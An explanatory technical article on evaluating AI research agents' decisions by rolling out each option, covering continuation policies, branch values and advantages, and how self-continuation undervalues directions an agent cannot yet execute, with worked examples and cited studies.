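# Who should carry on from a research decision when its value is measured by rollout

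## What it means to score a research decision by rolling it out

An AI research agent is a software system that uses a large language model to work through a research problem over many steps. It reads papers, proposes experiments, writes and runs the code, looks at the results and chooses what to try next. Most of these steps are routine, but a few are decisions that set the direction of everything that follows, such as whether to keep improving a known method or build a new one, whether to believe a surprising result or rerun it, and when to give up. Developers and evaluators want to know how well an agent makes those decisions. The final result of a run is a poor guide because it also depends on how well the agent carries them out.

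One way to measure a research decision is to return to the moment of choice, try each option, carry the work through to the end each time, and compare the results. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. There, an action's value is the reward expected after taking it. A research decision is followed by hours or days of work, and the score depends on who does that work.

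### A fork with two directions

Suppose an agent has a day of computing time to improve a small language model. Option A is to tune the existing training method by trying other learning rates, batch sizes and schedules. Option B is to build a new component for the model, which could help far more but requires difficult code and gives no benefit unless that code is fully correct.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models design experiments, sorts the solutions that agents submit into four categories. A "Tuned" solution follows an existing recipe, a "Composed" one combines published components, a "Modified" one changes the structure of at least one component, and an "Invented" one has at least one structural component that is new to the literature. Option A is Tuned, and Option B is at least Modified. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model label 540 submissions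 from 18 agents, and it found no Invented ones, so an evaluator who wants to score an Invented direction may have to supply it.

Real projects contain choices of this kind. In *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) gave agents 24 hours to improve the Residual Matrix Transformer, a language-model architecture that keeps its running internal state as a matrix instead of the usual vector. GPT-5.5, working alone, stayed close to conventional training and scaling choices. MIRA, their system for separating the choice of the next investigation from its execution, used the same model and ended up with learned gates that control how strongly each layer writes to each cell of the matrix. MIRA's design had the lowest loss (prediction error) of the three systems they compared. The bolder direction may not explain that result, because each system worked separately from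 the start and did its later work in its own way. Scoring the choice itself would require stopping a single run while both directions were open and trying both from there.

A *decision fork* is a point in a run where at least two directions are open and the state can be restored to try each of them. (*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for points where recorded runs diverge.) A *branch* is everything that follows from taking one direction at the fork. A *rollout* is one complete run of a branch, from the fork to a final result that can be scored. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two rollouts of the same branch can end differently.

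Restoring the state is difficult because it includes more than the files. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fork the runs of coding agents and require that any fixed sequence of actions have the same distribution of outcomes from the restored copy as from the original state. Their state includes the code files, the task description, the conversation so far and the output of earlier tool calls. In the research setting of Samanta and colleagues, it also includes the evidence from earlier investigations and the remaining budget. An evaluator who restores the files but not the remaining budget is running the rollout from a different state.

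### The definitions, and why they need a continuation policy

The *continuation policy*, written μ, is whoever or whatever acts after the fork. The notation follows *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), a study of mathematical reasoning in which one model, the base policy π, writes the steps of a solution and another, the "prover" μ, tries to finish from them. The separate letters distinguish the agent that decides from the agent that carries on, although both can be the same agent.

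Write s for the state at the fork, a for a direction and R for the score of the final result. The *branch value* is the expected final result of taking direction a in state s when μ does all the later work:

Q^μ(s,a) = E[ R | start in s, take a, then let μ act to the end ]

Now let μ(a|s) be the probability that μ would itself take direction a in that state. The *state value* is the average branch value, weighted by those probabilities:

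V^μ(s) = Σₐ μ(a|s) · Q^μ(s,a)

The *advantage* of a direction is how far its branch value lies above or below that average:

A^μ(s,a) = Q^μ(s,a) − V^μ(s)

None of the three has a value unless μ is specified. R depends on the state, the direction and every later action, and taking its expectation requires the probabilities that μ assigns to those later actions. "The value of the decision" is therefore incomplete without μ, much as "the travel time to the coast" is incomplete without saying whether one walks or drives.

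Defining the value as the best result anyone could reach from the branch still assumes a continuation policy, a perfect one that no evaluator can run. Samanta and colleagues define the value of continuing research for a fixed continuation policy and budget, and explicitly state that it is not the maximum attainable improvement.

Setlur and colleagues use a correct and an incorrect step in a maths problem to show how a step's score depends on the prover that continues from it. A strong prover reaches the right answer from both, so neither step changes its chance of success and both get an advantage of zero. A different prover succeeds only from the correct step, so the same two steps now get different scores from each other.

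### Working the example

Suppose a valid result scores 2 under research option A and 10 under option B, and either option scores 0 without one. The *execution rate* is the probability that a given continuation policy carries a direction through to a valid result. The agent facing the decision has an execution rate of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, while a stronger agent has 0.95 on A and 0.7 on B. Because failure scores 0, the branch value is the execution rate times the score for a valid result.

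| Who carries on | Execution rate, A | Execution rate, B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| A stronger agent | 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 7.0 |

A is the better decision by 0.8 if the agent carries on from its own choice, but B is better by 5.1 if the stronger agent takes over. The options, their payoffs and the moment of choice are the same in both rows.

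When does the ranking flip? Write p_A and p_B for the execution rates of whoever carries on. B has the higher value when

10 · p_B > 2 · p_A

and dividing both sides by 10 · p_A gives

p_B / p_A > 2/10 = 0.2

So B scores higher than A when B's execution rate divided by A's exceeds 0.2, the ratio of A's payoff to B's. This ratio of execution rates is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, for the agent itself and 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74, for the stronger agent, so B scores higher only if the stronger agent carries on.

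For fixed payoffs, the ranking depends only on the ratio of an agent's two success probabilities, not on its general strength. Take a third agent that is no better than the first at building new components (0.1) but much worse at routine tuning (0.45). Its values are 0.9 for A and 1.0 for B, so B ranks higher even though this agent is weaker overall. The bar for the ratio depends on the payoffs. If B's payoff were 30, the bar would drop to about 0.07 and the original agent would do better with B, at 3.0 against 1.8.

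The advantage also depends on how often μ would have taken each direction itself. Suppose the stronger agent would pick A and B equally often. Its state value is then 4.45, and the advantages are −2.55 for A and +2.55 for B. If it would pick B nine times in ten, the state value rises to 6.49 and B's advantage shrinks to 0.51, although B is worth exactly as much as before. A small advantage can therefore mean that a direction is mediocre, or that μ would nearly always have taken it anyway. This matters when comparing scores across forks, but it doesn't affect the ranking of options at one fork, because the same V^μ is subtracted from both and the gap stays at 5.1.

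An action's advantage is its value minus the average value of the agent's ordinary choices, which is not the same as the difference between two branches. Li and colleagues compare the action an agent took with a different action sampled at the same point. They show that this contrast becomes the classical advantage only in an idealised version, where the comparison action comes from the agent's ordinary choices and may be the same action again. In the example, A beats B by 0.8 under self-continuation, but A's advantage is only 0.4 if the agent would have picked the two equally often.

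These values are averages, so a single rollout can mislead. When the stronger agent carries on, one rollout of each branch puts A ahead whenever B fails and A succeeds, which happens 28.5% of the time (0.3 × 0.95). Under self-continuation, the averages are closer together and B's results vary between 0 and 10, so it would take about 60 rollouts of each branch to reduce the standard error of the difference to half of the 0.8 gap. At a day per rollout, that is four months of computing time for one decision.

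### What else belongs to the continuation policy

A description of μ needs to include the model that carries on and its tools, compute budget, time limit, sampling temperature and stopping rule, because all of these change the probability that a branch ends well.

A tighter budget or time limit usually affects some options more than others. Suppose it leaves the stronger agent's rate on A at 0.95 but cuts its rate on B from 0.7 to 0.15, because difficult code takes longer to debug. B is now worth 1.5 and A is worth 1.9, so the ranking has flipped back even though the agent is the same. Jaffe and Sherburn let the model under test choose experiments, which a fixed coding agent carries out. They allow each run 40 hours on an H100 (a data-centre graphics processor) or 120 hours of clock time, whichever runs out first. They add that their scores are relative to the compute budget, coding agent,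 tasks and human baselines, and can change if any of these do.

The sampling temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to use software tools, sets it to 1.0 at the fork to get different options, and to 0 afterwards so that the model always continues with its most likely next word. Both branches start from the same restored state and have the same tools and step limits. This removes nearly all the luck from the comparison, but it also means that an execution rate of 0.1 can't be measured, because the single continuation either succeeds or fails, and most likely it fails. If it fails, the measured value of B is 0, even though the agent would have earned 1.0 on average at its ordinary temperature.

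People probably overlook the stopping rule most often. In a test on olympiad proofs, Samanta and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 answering directly earned 67.1% of the marks, while MIRA, built on the same model, earned 100%. All the systems had the same time limit, but the simpler ones submitted much earlier. When the researchers made them continue until they produced as much text as MIRA, most of the gap closed. The test used proofs rather than experiments, but a stopping rule can also change the values at a research fork. Suppose the original agent has a rule to abandon B after a few failed attempts and return to A, which it then completes half the time. B's value rises from 1.0 to 1.9 (the extra 0.9 is 0.9 × 0.5 × 2), just above A's 1.8.

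Each of these settings has to match across the branches, and a line of arithmetic shows why. Suppose an evaluator lets the stronger agent finish B but has the original agent finish A. The difference is 7.0 − 1.8 = 5.2 in favour of B. It splits into two parts:

5.2 = (1.0 − 1.8) + (7.0 − 1.0) = −0.8 + 6.0

The −0.8 is the effect of choosing B over A when the original agent does the work, and the 6.0 is the effect of replacing that agent with a better one. Their total is positive, so treating it as the value of the choice would wrongly suggest that the original agent should choose B. A mismatch in tools or hours causes the same kind of error on a smaller scale.

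*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tries to run its experiments under matched conditions. Agents propose and rank small experiments, and two fixed executors carry out all of them, including those ranked last. Each experiment gets one A100 graphics processor for at most 45 minutes, and all the experiments that one model proposes from a given paper go to the same executor, barring refusals and overruns. However, on one of the seven papers, 53 of the 60 experiments ran on newer H200 machines under the same time limit, so 45 minutes did not provide the same amount of computation in every case. Branches with matched limits can also use different amounts of the time allowed. If B needs the whole day and A is finished by noon, that is a difference between the two directions themselves.

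### Four candidates for μ

In *self-continuation*, the agent whose decision is being scored also does the later work, so the score measures what the direction is worth when that agent pursues it. A *reference agent* is a fixed agent, usually a stronger one, that continues every branch regardless of which agent made the decision. *Best-of-n continuation* runs a branch n times and scores it by the best or the selected result, which changes the values in the example again. People can also carry out the chosen direction, in which case the score measures what it is worth to a team of human researchers with their own skills and working hours.

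## When the agent carries on from its own decision

Under self-continuation, μ is the deciding agent itself, written π. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the agent. All its settings stay the same for every rollout, and it carries no memory from one rollout to the next.
2. Restore the state at the fork.
3. Force one option, by entering it in the agent's history as its own next step and carrying it out.
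4. Let the agent work until it stops or the budget runs out, then score the final result.
5. Go back to step 2 several times for each option, with fresh random seeds, and average the scores option by option.

The average for option a estimates Q^π(s,a). *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) analyses a planner that works this way and separates the sampling error, which comes from averaging too few rollouts, from the error of continuing with an agent that is far from optimal. More rollouts reduce only the sampling error.

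Scoring a decision by its best rollout instead of the average would give it credit for good luck. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (Admoni, Ziser and colleagues, 2026) ran several continuations of a game-playing agent from the same state and resumed play from the end of the one that looked best. In the main setting, the survival game Craftax, this raised the agent's return by 12.8%. But with the stronger of the two agents tested, all the continuations began with the same action at 84.9% of the branching points. Most of the gain came from picking a lucky outcome of an unchanged decision.

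### What the advantage measures

The advantage A^π(s,a) is the expected gain from changing this one decision and leaving the agent otherwise as it is. In the earlier example, if the agent normally picks tuning (A) and building a new component (B) equally often, making it choose A for this decision raises its expected result from 1.4 to 1.8, so A's advantage is 0.4.

An agent's advantages always average zero over its own choices. In an example from *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026), two actions are worth 1 and 2, and the agent takes them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. Its average value is 1.7, so the advantages are −0.7 and +0.3, and they average 0.3 × (−0.7) + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.

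### Why an agent can act on these scores

Each score assumes that every other decision stays as it was. A developer who uses the scores to correct many decisions at once breaks that assumption, and it isn't obvious that the corrections will work together. The policy improvement theorem guarantees that they do no harm. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) states it in terms of advantage, for an old policy π and a new policy π′:

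If Σₐ π′(a|s) · A^π(s,a) ≥ 0 in every state s, then V^π′(s) ≥ V^π(s) in every state s.

The simplest policy that meets the condition takes the option with the highest branch value in every state. Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the rollout policy and proves, by working backwards from the end of the task, that it does at least as well as the old policy. With no decisions left, the two policies are worth the same. Suppose the rollout policy does at least as well as the old one from the next step onwards. At the current step, it takes the option that scored best with the old policy carrying on, which is at least as good as the old policy's usual choice. Since it also does the later work at least as well, it is no worse from the current step. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start.

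Adding a second decision to the example shows what the theorem does and does not guarantee. Suppose the first version of B's new component always fails its test, and the agent can then patch or rewrite it. Patching never works, and rewriting works one time in five. The agent picks each option half the time, so the execution rate is 0.1, as before.

| Decision | Option | Value if the original agent carries on | Advantage |
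|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | A (tune) | 1.8 | +0.4 |
| Direction | B (build) | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Repair | Patch | 0 | −1.0 |
| Repair | Rewrite | 2.0 | +1.0 |

An agent that takes the higher-scoring option each time will choose A, and would rewrite if it ever reached a repair. It earns 1.8, up from 1.4, as the theorem guarantees, but choosing B and then rewriting would earn 2.0. B scored badly because the agent finishing it still patched half the time. This is a small example of how self-continuation undervalues directions the agent can't yet execute.

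A second round of scoring fixes this. With the improved agent carrying on, B is worth 2.0 and A is still worth 1.8, so the agent switches to B. Alternating between scoring and improving is called policy iteration. It is guaranteed to reach the best policy only in problems small enough to store a separate value for every state, and research is too large for that.

The scores of single decisions add up if they are taken along the new agent's path. Kakade and Langford proved in 2002 that the difference between two policies' expected results equals the sum of the old policy's advantages for the decisions the new policy makes, averaged over the new policy's runs (*Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) restates the theorem). For the agent that builds and then rewrites, the sum is −0.4 + 1.0 = 0.6, which equals the difference in expected results, 2.0 − 1.4. The −0.4 is the correct change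 in expected result from switching to B and changing nothing else, but it is a poor estimate for a developer who is about to fix the agent's repairs as well.

### Backgammon rollouts

The word "rollout" comes from backgammon, where rolling out a position means playing it to the end many times with different dice to estimate its value. Galperin (1994) presented rollouts as a way to improve a program's decisions during play, and Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, tested the idea on base players ranging from a random one to TD-Gammon, a very strong neural network. For each legal move, their program played out the rest of the game many times, with the same base player choosing the moves for both sides. It then made the move with the best average result.

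Three simple networks lost to TD-Gammon's basic setting by 0.32 to 0.65 points per game. When the same networks chose their moves by rollout, without further training, they played it about even, with results between −0.02 and +0.04 points per game. Rollout even cut the random player's average loss per decision, compared with the best available move, from 0.330 points to 0.131. Theory guarantees that rollout improves play but not by how much, and the size of the improvement surprised Tesauro and Galperin.

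Competing moves often differed by about 0.01 points, so separating them took 10,000 or more games per move. The program saved time by dropping moves that were clearly worse or practically equivalent, but choosing a single move still required about a million decisions by the base player. That was feasible because the fastest networks chose a move in 0.2 milliseconds. A language-model agent takes far longer over each step, and recent work uses very few rollouts.

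### How recent systems do it

Yuan and colleagues run each branch once. Their tool-using model first works through a task greedily (at temperature 0), and they keep up to ten decision points from that run as forks. At each fork they compare the step the model took with two alternatives sampled from the same model. The model then finishes every branch greedily, and an automatic check marks the result as a success or a failure. This takes at most 21 complete runs per task, the original plus two alternatives at each of ten forks. A single run per option can be enough here because, as Tesauro and Galperin point out, there is nothing to average if the task is deterministic (and the agent is too).

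Yuan and colleagues collected 1,150 pairs of options, each from a decision point where one option succeeded and the other failed. They trained the model to prefer the successful decision, leaving the later steps out of the training. Scores on three tool-use benchmarks rose from 85.1 to 88.2, from 60.6 to 62.8 and from 52.8 to 56.2, though one category of the second benchmark fell by 1.5 points. These gains are modest next to those from the earlier training on worked examples, which had raised the first benchmark from 52.4 to 85.1.

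Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Move?*, use several short rollouts per option instead. They took 1,024 states from the sliding-tile game 2048, tried all four moves in each, and let a frozen copy of the model play on four times after each move, for a total of 16,384 branches per model. Each branch lasted ten decisions, including the forced move, and a move's value was the average gain in game score over its four branches. In one state, sliding left and sliding right both earned 24 points immediately, but after ten decisions the average gain was 144 for right and 67 for left.

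They rescaled the values in each state so that the best move got a reward of 1 and the worst got 0, then trained models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters on those rewards. Across 170 tasks in 34 games, average progress towards the task goals rose from 13.3% to 36.9% for the 2-billion model, from 11.3% to 40.5% for the 4-billion model and from 28.8% to 41.8% for the 9-billion model. These gains are relative to the same models before this training, so they don't isolate the effect of the branch values. Responses with no legal move also earned zero, so part of the gain may come from better-formed answers.

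The ten-decision limit would be a serious problem in research. Option B yields no reward until the component works, so a rollout that stops earlier gives it a value of 0, however promising it is. Tesauro and Galperin also cut some rollouts short, after 7 or 11 steps, but they added the network's estimate of the position reached. Yang and colleagues add no such estimate and say their method remains untested on long-horizon decisions. Truncation also weakens the improvement guarantee. *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (2024) warns that choosing by truncated rollouts can do worse than the base policy, although the known examples are artificial and such cases seem rare in practice.

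Both systems score their branches only once, using the model from before this training. The trained model is a different continuation policy, so the old scores no longer apply to its branches, much as B's value changed in the second round of the example. Li and colleagues instead create new branches throughout their coding agent's training. They fork each run at up to four decisions, and the current model finishes one alternative at each. The difference between the final results of the original run and the alternative replaces the usual training signal for that decision. Each result is a pass or a fail, so a single difference can only be −1, 0 or 1 and is a very noisy estimate. Even so, their model solved 41.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, against 36.7% for a model trained for the same length of time on final results alone.

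### Greedy continuation scores a different agent

Greedy continuation can reverse the ranking of the options, as well as give a value of 0 to a direction that the agent would sometimes complete when sampling. Suppose that success under A and B each depends on one later step. The agent finds the working approach to that step with probability 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B, and a valid result is still worth 2 under A and 10 under B. When the agent samples, A is worth 1.2 and B is worth 4.0. When it is greedy, it always takes the more likely approach, so A always succeeds and B never does, which makes their values 2.0 and 0.

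Greedy branch values, like those of Yuan and colleagues, are therefore right for an agent that will also run greedily. If the agent samples in use, they are the values of a different agent's branches, and the improvement theorem no longer covers the agent in use. Li and colleagues have the opposite mismatch, since they sample the continuations but test the trained model greedily. Yang and colleagues use a temperature of 1.0 for both the continuations and the final test. To measure what a decision is worth to an agent in use, an evaluator should copy the settings the agent will run with, even though this takes more rollouts.

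### Why these scores can't compare agents

Self-continuation is a sound way to study how one agent could improve its own decisions, but it doesn't work for ranking different agents by how well they choose. If the original agent and the stronger one from the earlier example both choose A from the same restored state, the value is 1.8 for the original agent and 1.9 for the stronger one. If both choose B, the values are 1.0 and 7.0. The agents made the same decision in each case, so the whole difference in value comes from their later work.

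Switching to advantages doesn't help. If each agent normally picks A and B equally often, choosing A has an advantage of +0.4 for the original agent and −2.55 for the stronger one, so the same choice counts as good for one and bad for the other. Averaging over many decisions doesn't help either, because an agent's advantages average zero over its own choices. Any agent that chooses as it normally does therefore has an expected average of zero, however good or bad its judgment is.

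An evaluator could instead measure how much each choice loses compared with the best option at the fork. This removes the zero average but rewards incompetence. An agent that can't complete any direction gets a value of 0 on every branch, so every choice it makes has a loss of zero, which is the best possible score.

The same problem affects branch values from different versions of a model. Yang and colleagues use a frozen copy of each of their three model sizes to carry on from that model's own moves, so a gain of 144 for a move under one model can't be compared with the gain for the same move under another. They compare the models by having them play the test games.

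Tesauro and Galperin graded the decisions of different players, using one player, TD-Gammon, for all the rollouts. TD-Gammon rolled out every legal move in about 800 positions, and each player's loss was the difference in value between its move and the best one, so two players that made the same move got the same grade. The grades agreed with the results of full games. TD-Gammon's basic setting lost 0.0120 points per decision and one of the simple networks with rollouts lost 0.0124, and these two had played each other about even. However, TD-Gammon was also one of the players being graded. When it chose its moves by rollout, its loss shrank by a factor of 6.6, the largest improvement in the study. Tesauro and Galperin were suspicious of that figure because the same network had produced the grades.

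## Why an agent's own continuation marks down work it cannot yet do

Under self-continuation, a direction can score badly because it leads nowhere or because the agent can't carry it out. The branch value is a single number, so it doesn't distinguish the two. An evaluator who wants to know which reason applies has to split the value into a part for each.

### Worth and execution rate

Define the *worth* of a direction, w(a), as the expected score among the runs that reach a valid result, and write p(a) for the execution rate. If every other run scores 0, then

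Q^μ(s,a) = p(a) · w(a)

A direction worth 2 with an execution rate of 0.9 has a branch value of 1.8, and so does a direction worth 36 with an execution rate of 0.05. An evaluator who sees only the branch value can't tell a routine job from a very valuable one that the agent nearly always fails to complete.

The worth of a research direction also depends a little on who does the work. If an agent can complete a difficult direction only by simplifying it, its valid results measure the worth of the simplified version.

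Only completed runs provide evidence about a decision's worth, and they are rare when the execution rate is low. If the execution rate is p, all n rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.05, ten rollouts all fail 60% of the time, and an evaluator needs 59 rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one valid result.

### The floor

Rollouts can't separate good directions from poor ones when the agent nearly always fails at both, just as an exam on which nearly everyone scores zero can't separate good students from poor ones. Suppose two difficult directions are worth 10 and 1, and the agent completes either of them 2% of the time. Their branch values are 0.2 and 0.02, so the gap between them shrinks from 9 to 0.18. With ten rollouts of each, there is a 67% chance that all twenty fail and both directions get a measured value of 0.

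Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, met this problem while training a model to grade the steps of mathematical solutions. They scored each step by having a second model finish the solution from there many times and taking the share of correct answers. On hard problems, the second model often missed the answer even when it started from a correct step. If every attempt failed, the step scored 0, which marked it as an error and set the scores of all later steps to 0.

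Their remedy was to run more rollouts where success was rare, with 128 completions per step on problems with an estimated success rate below 0.1 and 32 on those at 0.9 or above. This makes a correct step less likely to fail every rollout, but one with a 1% chance of success still fails all 128 times in 28% of cases. They also discarded any problem on which 2,048 attempts produced no correct solution. An evaluator who applied that filter to research forks would discard those where the agent cannot yet succeed in any direction.

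Zhao and colleagues also judged each step by dividing the success rate after it by the rate before it. A step that raises the rate from 0.02 to 0.04 then counts as much as one that raises it from 0.4 to 0.8. This ratio is a sensible correction when comparing steps across easy and hard problems, but it doesn't help to choose between options at a single fork, because dividing all their values by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

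### When a later decision hides the value of an earlier one

Poor judgment later in a branch has the same effect as poor coding. Suppose direction A pays 2. Direction B pays nothing in itself but leads to a second fork, where one follow-up is worth 0 and another is worth 10. The agent can carry out either follow-up without difficulty, but it picks the worthless one with probability 0.95. The value of B is

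0.95 · 0 + 0.05 · 10 = 0.5

so self-continuation ranks B well below A, although the best path through B pays five times as much.

As in the earlier example with the repairs, also scoring the second fork would show which path is better, and B would be worth 10 once the agent learned to take that path.

The difficulty is that the agent has to reach the second fork. Training systems usually collect their forks from the agent's own runs, and an agent that never takes B never produces a run with that fork in it. Let b be the probability that the agent takes B, and q the probability that it then picks the good follow-up. Its expected result is

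J = 2(1 − b) + 10bq

Raising b changes J at the rate 10q − 2, which is −1.5 when q is 0.05, so training on final results pushes b down. Raising q changes J at the rate 10b, so as b approaches 0, training also stops improving q. B overtakes A only if q passes 0.2, which is unlikely once the agent has nearly stopped choosing B.

The policy improvement theorem allows this, because an agent that settles on A does no worse than before. To find the path worth 10, an evaluator has to force B and then score the choices that follow it, which means running more rollouts in a branch that has already scored badly.

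### Cliff walking

The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), illustrates the same tension with an agent that crosses a grid beside a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every move and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. It usually makes the move it rates highest, but one time in ten it moves at random.

They compare two learning methods. Both update the estimated value of a move from the reward it brings and the estimated value of what follows. Sarsa uses the move that the agent actually makes next, random ones included, so it learns values under self-continuation. Q-learning assumes the best available next move:

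Q(S,A) ← Q(S,A) + α [ R + maxₐ Q(S′,a) − Q(S,A) ]

Here S′ is the state after the move and α sets the size of the update.

A random move beside the cliff goes over the edge one time in four, so each step there carries a 2.5% risk of losing 100 points. The expected loss of 2.5 points is more than an ordinary move loses, even before counting the walk back from the start. Sarsa learns a longer route away from the edge, while Q-learning learns the shortest route, which runs along the edge. The Q-learning agent occasionally falls off, so it scores lower during training even though it has learned the values of the best policy. If the developer gradually reduces the random moves to nothing, both methods arrive at the route along the edge.

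Sarsa's low value for the edge is correct for an agent that stumbles one time in ten, but it is too low once the agent stops stumbling. A developer can turn off stumbling in the grid by changing a setting. A research agent's failures usually take further training to remove, and nobody knows in advance how many of them that training will eliminate.

### Partners who are still learning

A closely related failure occurs in cooperative learning, where several agents share a reward and each has to learn the value of its own actions while the others still act more or less at random. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) gives the example of two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal. They will succeed if they attack together, but a hunter who attacks alone will be seriously injured, so attacking looks like a mistake to each hunter as long as the other is unreliable.

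*Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) gives a small example in which two agents each choose a, b or c and receive the same reward.

| One agent's action | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 10 |
| b | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3.67 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 6 | 7 | 4.33 | 7 |

The best result needs both agents to play *a*, but *a* has the worst average payoff against a random partner. Agents that learn from averages therefore tend to settle on *c* and earn 7 instead of 10. This is called *relative overgeneralization*, where agents prefer an inferior combination because each action in it does better with arbitrary partners. Adding exploration may not be enough, since agents can settle on the inferior combination even when they choose actions with a lot of randomness.

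Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how reliable the partner has to be. In their game, two agents each choose among three actions. They earn 3 if both play A, lose 6 if only one does, and get 0 otherwise. If the partner plays A with probability p, then A is worth 3p − 6(1 − p) and either alternative is worth −6p, so A is better only when p exceeds 2/5. A partner that picks at random plays A a third of the time, just short of the threshold.

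In a research rollout, the agent depends on itself a few hours later as it would on an unreliable partner. Wei and Luke handle unreliable partners with a learner that first values an action by the best reward it has brought, then gradually shifts to the average. Using the best reward keeps a partner's early mistakes from counting against an action, but it also gives credit for luck, so this leniency has to end. It makes sense for errors that training will remove, but if the errors persist, the average is the right measure from the start.

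### Evidence from automated research

The system in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows this undervaluing in research itself. Its executor takes a research idea in plain language, has a language model write the code changes, and runs the experiment. In the first of its two tasks, pre-training, ideas have to lower the loss of a small language model after 25 minutes of training. In the second, post-training, they have to improve GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, so that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solves more maths problems.

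Claude-4.5-Sonnet proposed 50 ideas for each task. When it also wrote the code, 84% of the post-training ideas and 90% of the pre-training ideas produced a valid result. When GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas, the rates were 42% and 78%. At least 21 of the 50 post-training ideas worked with Claude's code but failed with GPT-5's. If failures count as 0 and the completed ideas score equally well with either model, switching from Claude to GPT-5 halves the average post-training score. Part of the difference may be because a model can follow its own instructions more easily.

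The researchers then trained another model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas. Its reward was the executor's result, or 0 if the idea failed to run. Only the proposer learned, so this wasn't strictly self-continuation, but the effect is the same because whatever the executor can't do counts against the idea.

The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the post-training task and from 0.194 to 0.246 on the pre-training task, but the best reward showed no clear upward trend on either. On the pre-training task, the model converged on two simple ideas, replacing one normalisation layer with another and averaging weights over the course of training. These ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. The model's reasoning before each proposal also became much shorter. Early in training, the ideas with the longest reasoning failed to run more often than those with the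 shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning went with more complex ideas.

The pre-training reward made this outcome especially likely. It is 1 divided by the loss, so the unmodified baseline, with a loss of 3.255, would earn 0.307. The best idea from their separate search procedure, with a loss of 3.141, would earn 0.318, only 0.011 more. A failed run earns zero, so an idea that good would have to run successfully at least 96% as often as a trivial change to earn the same average. Because the average includes these zeros, the higher average reward may also mostly reflect more runs finishing.

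Si and colleagues describe the executor's inability to implement some promising ideas as a source of noise in the reward. "Bias" would be more accurate, because the error always lowers the scores of ideas that are hard to build, so it doesn't average out over many ideas as noise would.

Claude-4.5-Opus, for example, proposed "Causal Context Compression", which mixes the previous two or three tokens into the current one before each attention layer, but the idea never ran. Si and colleagues note its similarity to the Canon layer, which Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025) had recently introduced. Canon layers add a weighted sum of neighbouring tokens and reportedly double reasoning depth, among other gains. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) puts them at about 0.15% of the parameters in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. This doesn't prove that the proposed idea would have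 lowered a small model's loss within 25 minutes, but it does make 0 a poor estimate of the idea's value.

### Telling a failed idea from a failed implementation

A crashed run doesn't measure a direction's worth, but recording it as 0 treats it as a bad result. The simplest precaution is to report, for every direction, how many runs reached a valid result and the average score of those runs.

How much a failure should count against an idea depends on who tried it. Suppose an evaluator thinks an idea has a 50% chance of being good, that a good idea succeeds whenever the agent implements it correctly, and that a bad one never succeeds. After one failure, the probability that the idea is good is

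(1 − p) / (2 − p)

where p is the agent's execution rate on ideas of this kind. If the agent implements 90% of them correctly, the probability drops from 50% to 9%. If it implements 10% of them correctly, the probability drops only to 47%, and the evaluator would need 22 independent failures to reach 9%. Repeated attempts that contain the same bug aren't independent and add almost nothing.

Runs that finish can also contain failed implementations. During the search, GPT-5's algorithmic ideas for pre-training had a worse average loss than its changes to existing settings (3.894 against 3.254), but its best algorithmic idea beat its best settings change (3.170 against 3.195). Claude-4.5-Opus showed the same pattern. The poor average could come from bad ideas or from code that ran but did the wrong thing, and both count as successes in a completion rate.

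Some ideas come with a built-in test of their code. One idea that ran successfully adds an adjustable weight to each of the model's residual connections, the paths that carry a layer's input past it, and starts every weight at 1.0. At that setting the modified model is identical to the baseline, so if their losses differ before training, the code is wrong. Other components often have a setting that switches them off, and the evaluator can use it to check that the model reproduces the baseline's result.

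For ideas without such a setting, an evaluator can commission several implementations that share no code. If they all pass their checks and give similarly poor results, the idea is probably bad. If the results vary widely, the outcome depends on the implementation. The executor that Si and colleagues built requests ten versions of the code but runs only the first that fits onto the baseline, so it tests each idea with a single implementation.

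The cause of a crash also matters. Most of the execution errors came from ideas that needed complicated changes or software packages that the environment didn't support. A missing package isn't evidence against the idea or the agent's ability, and installing it takes far less work than training a better agent.

### Is the markdown an error?

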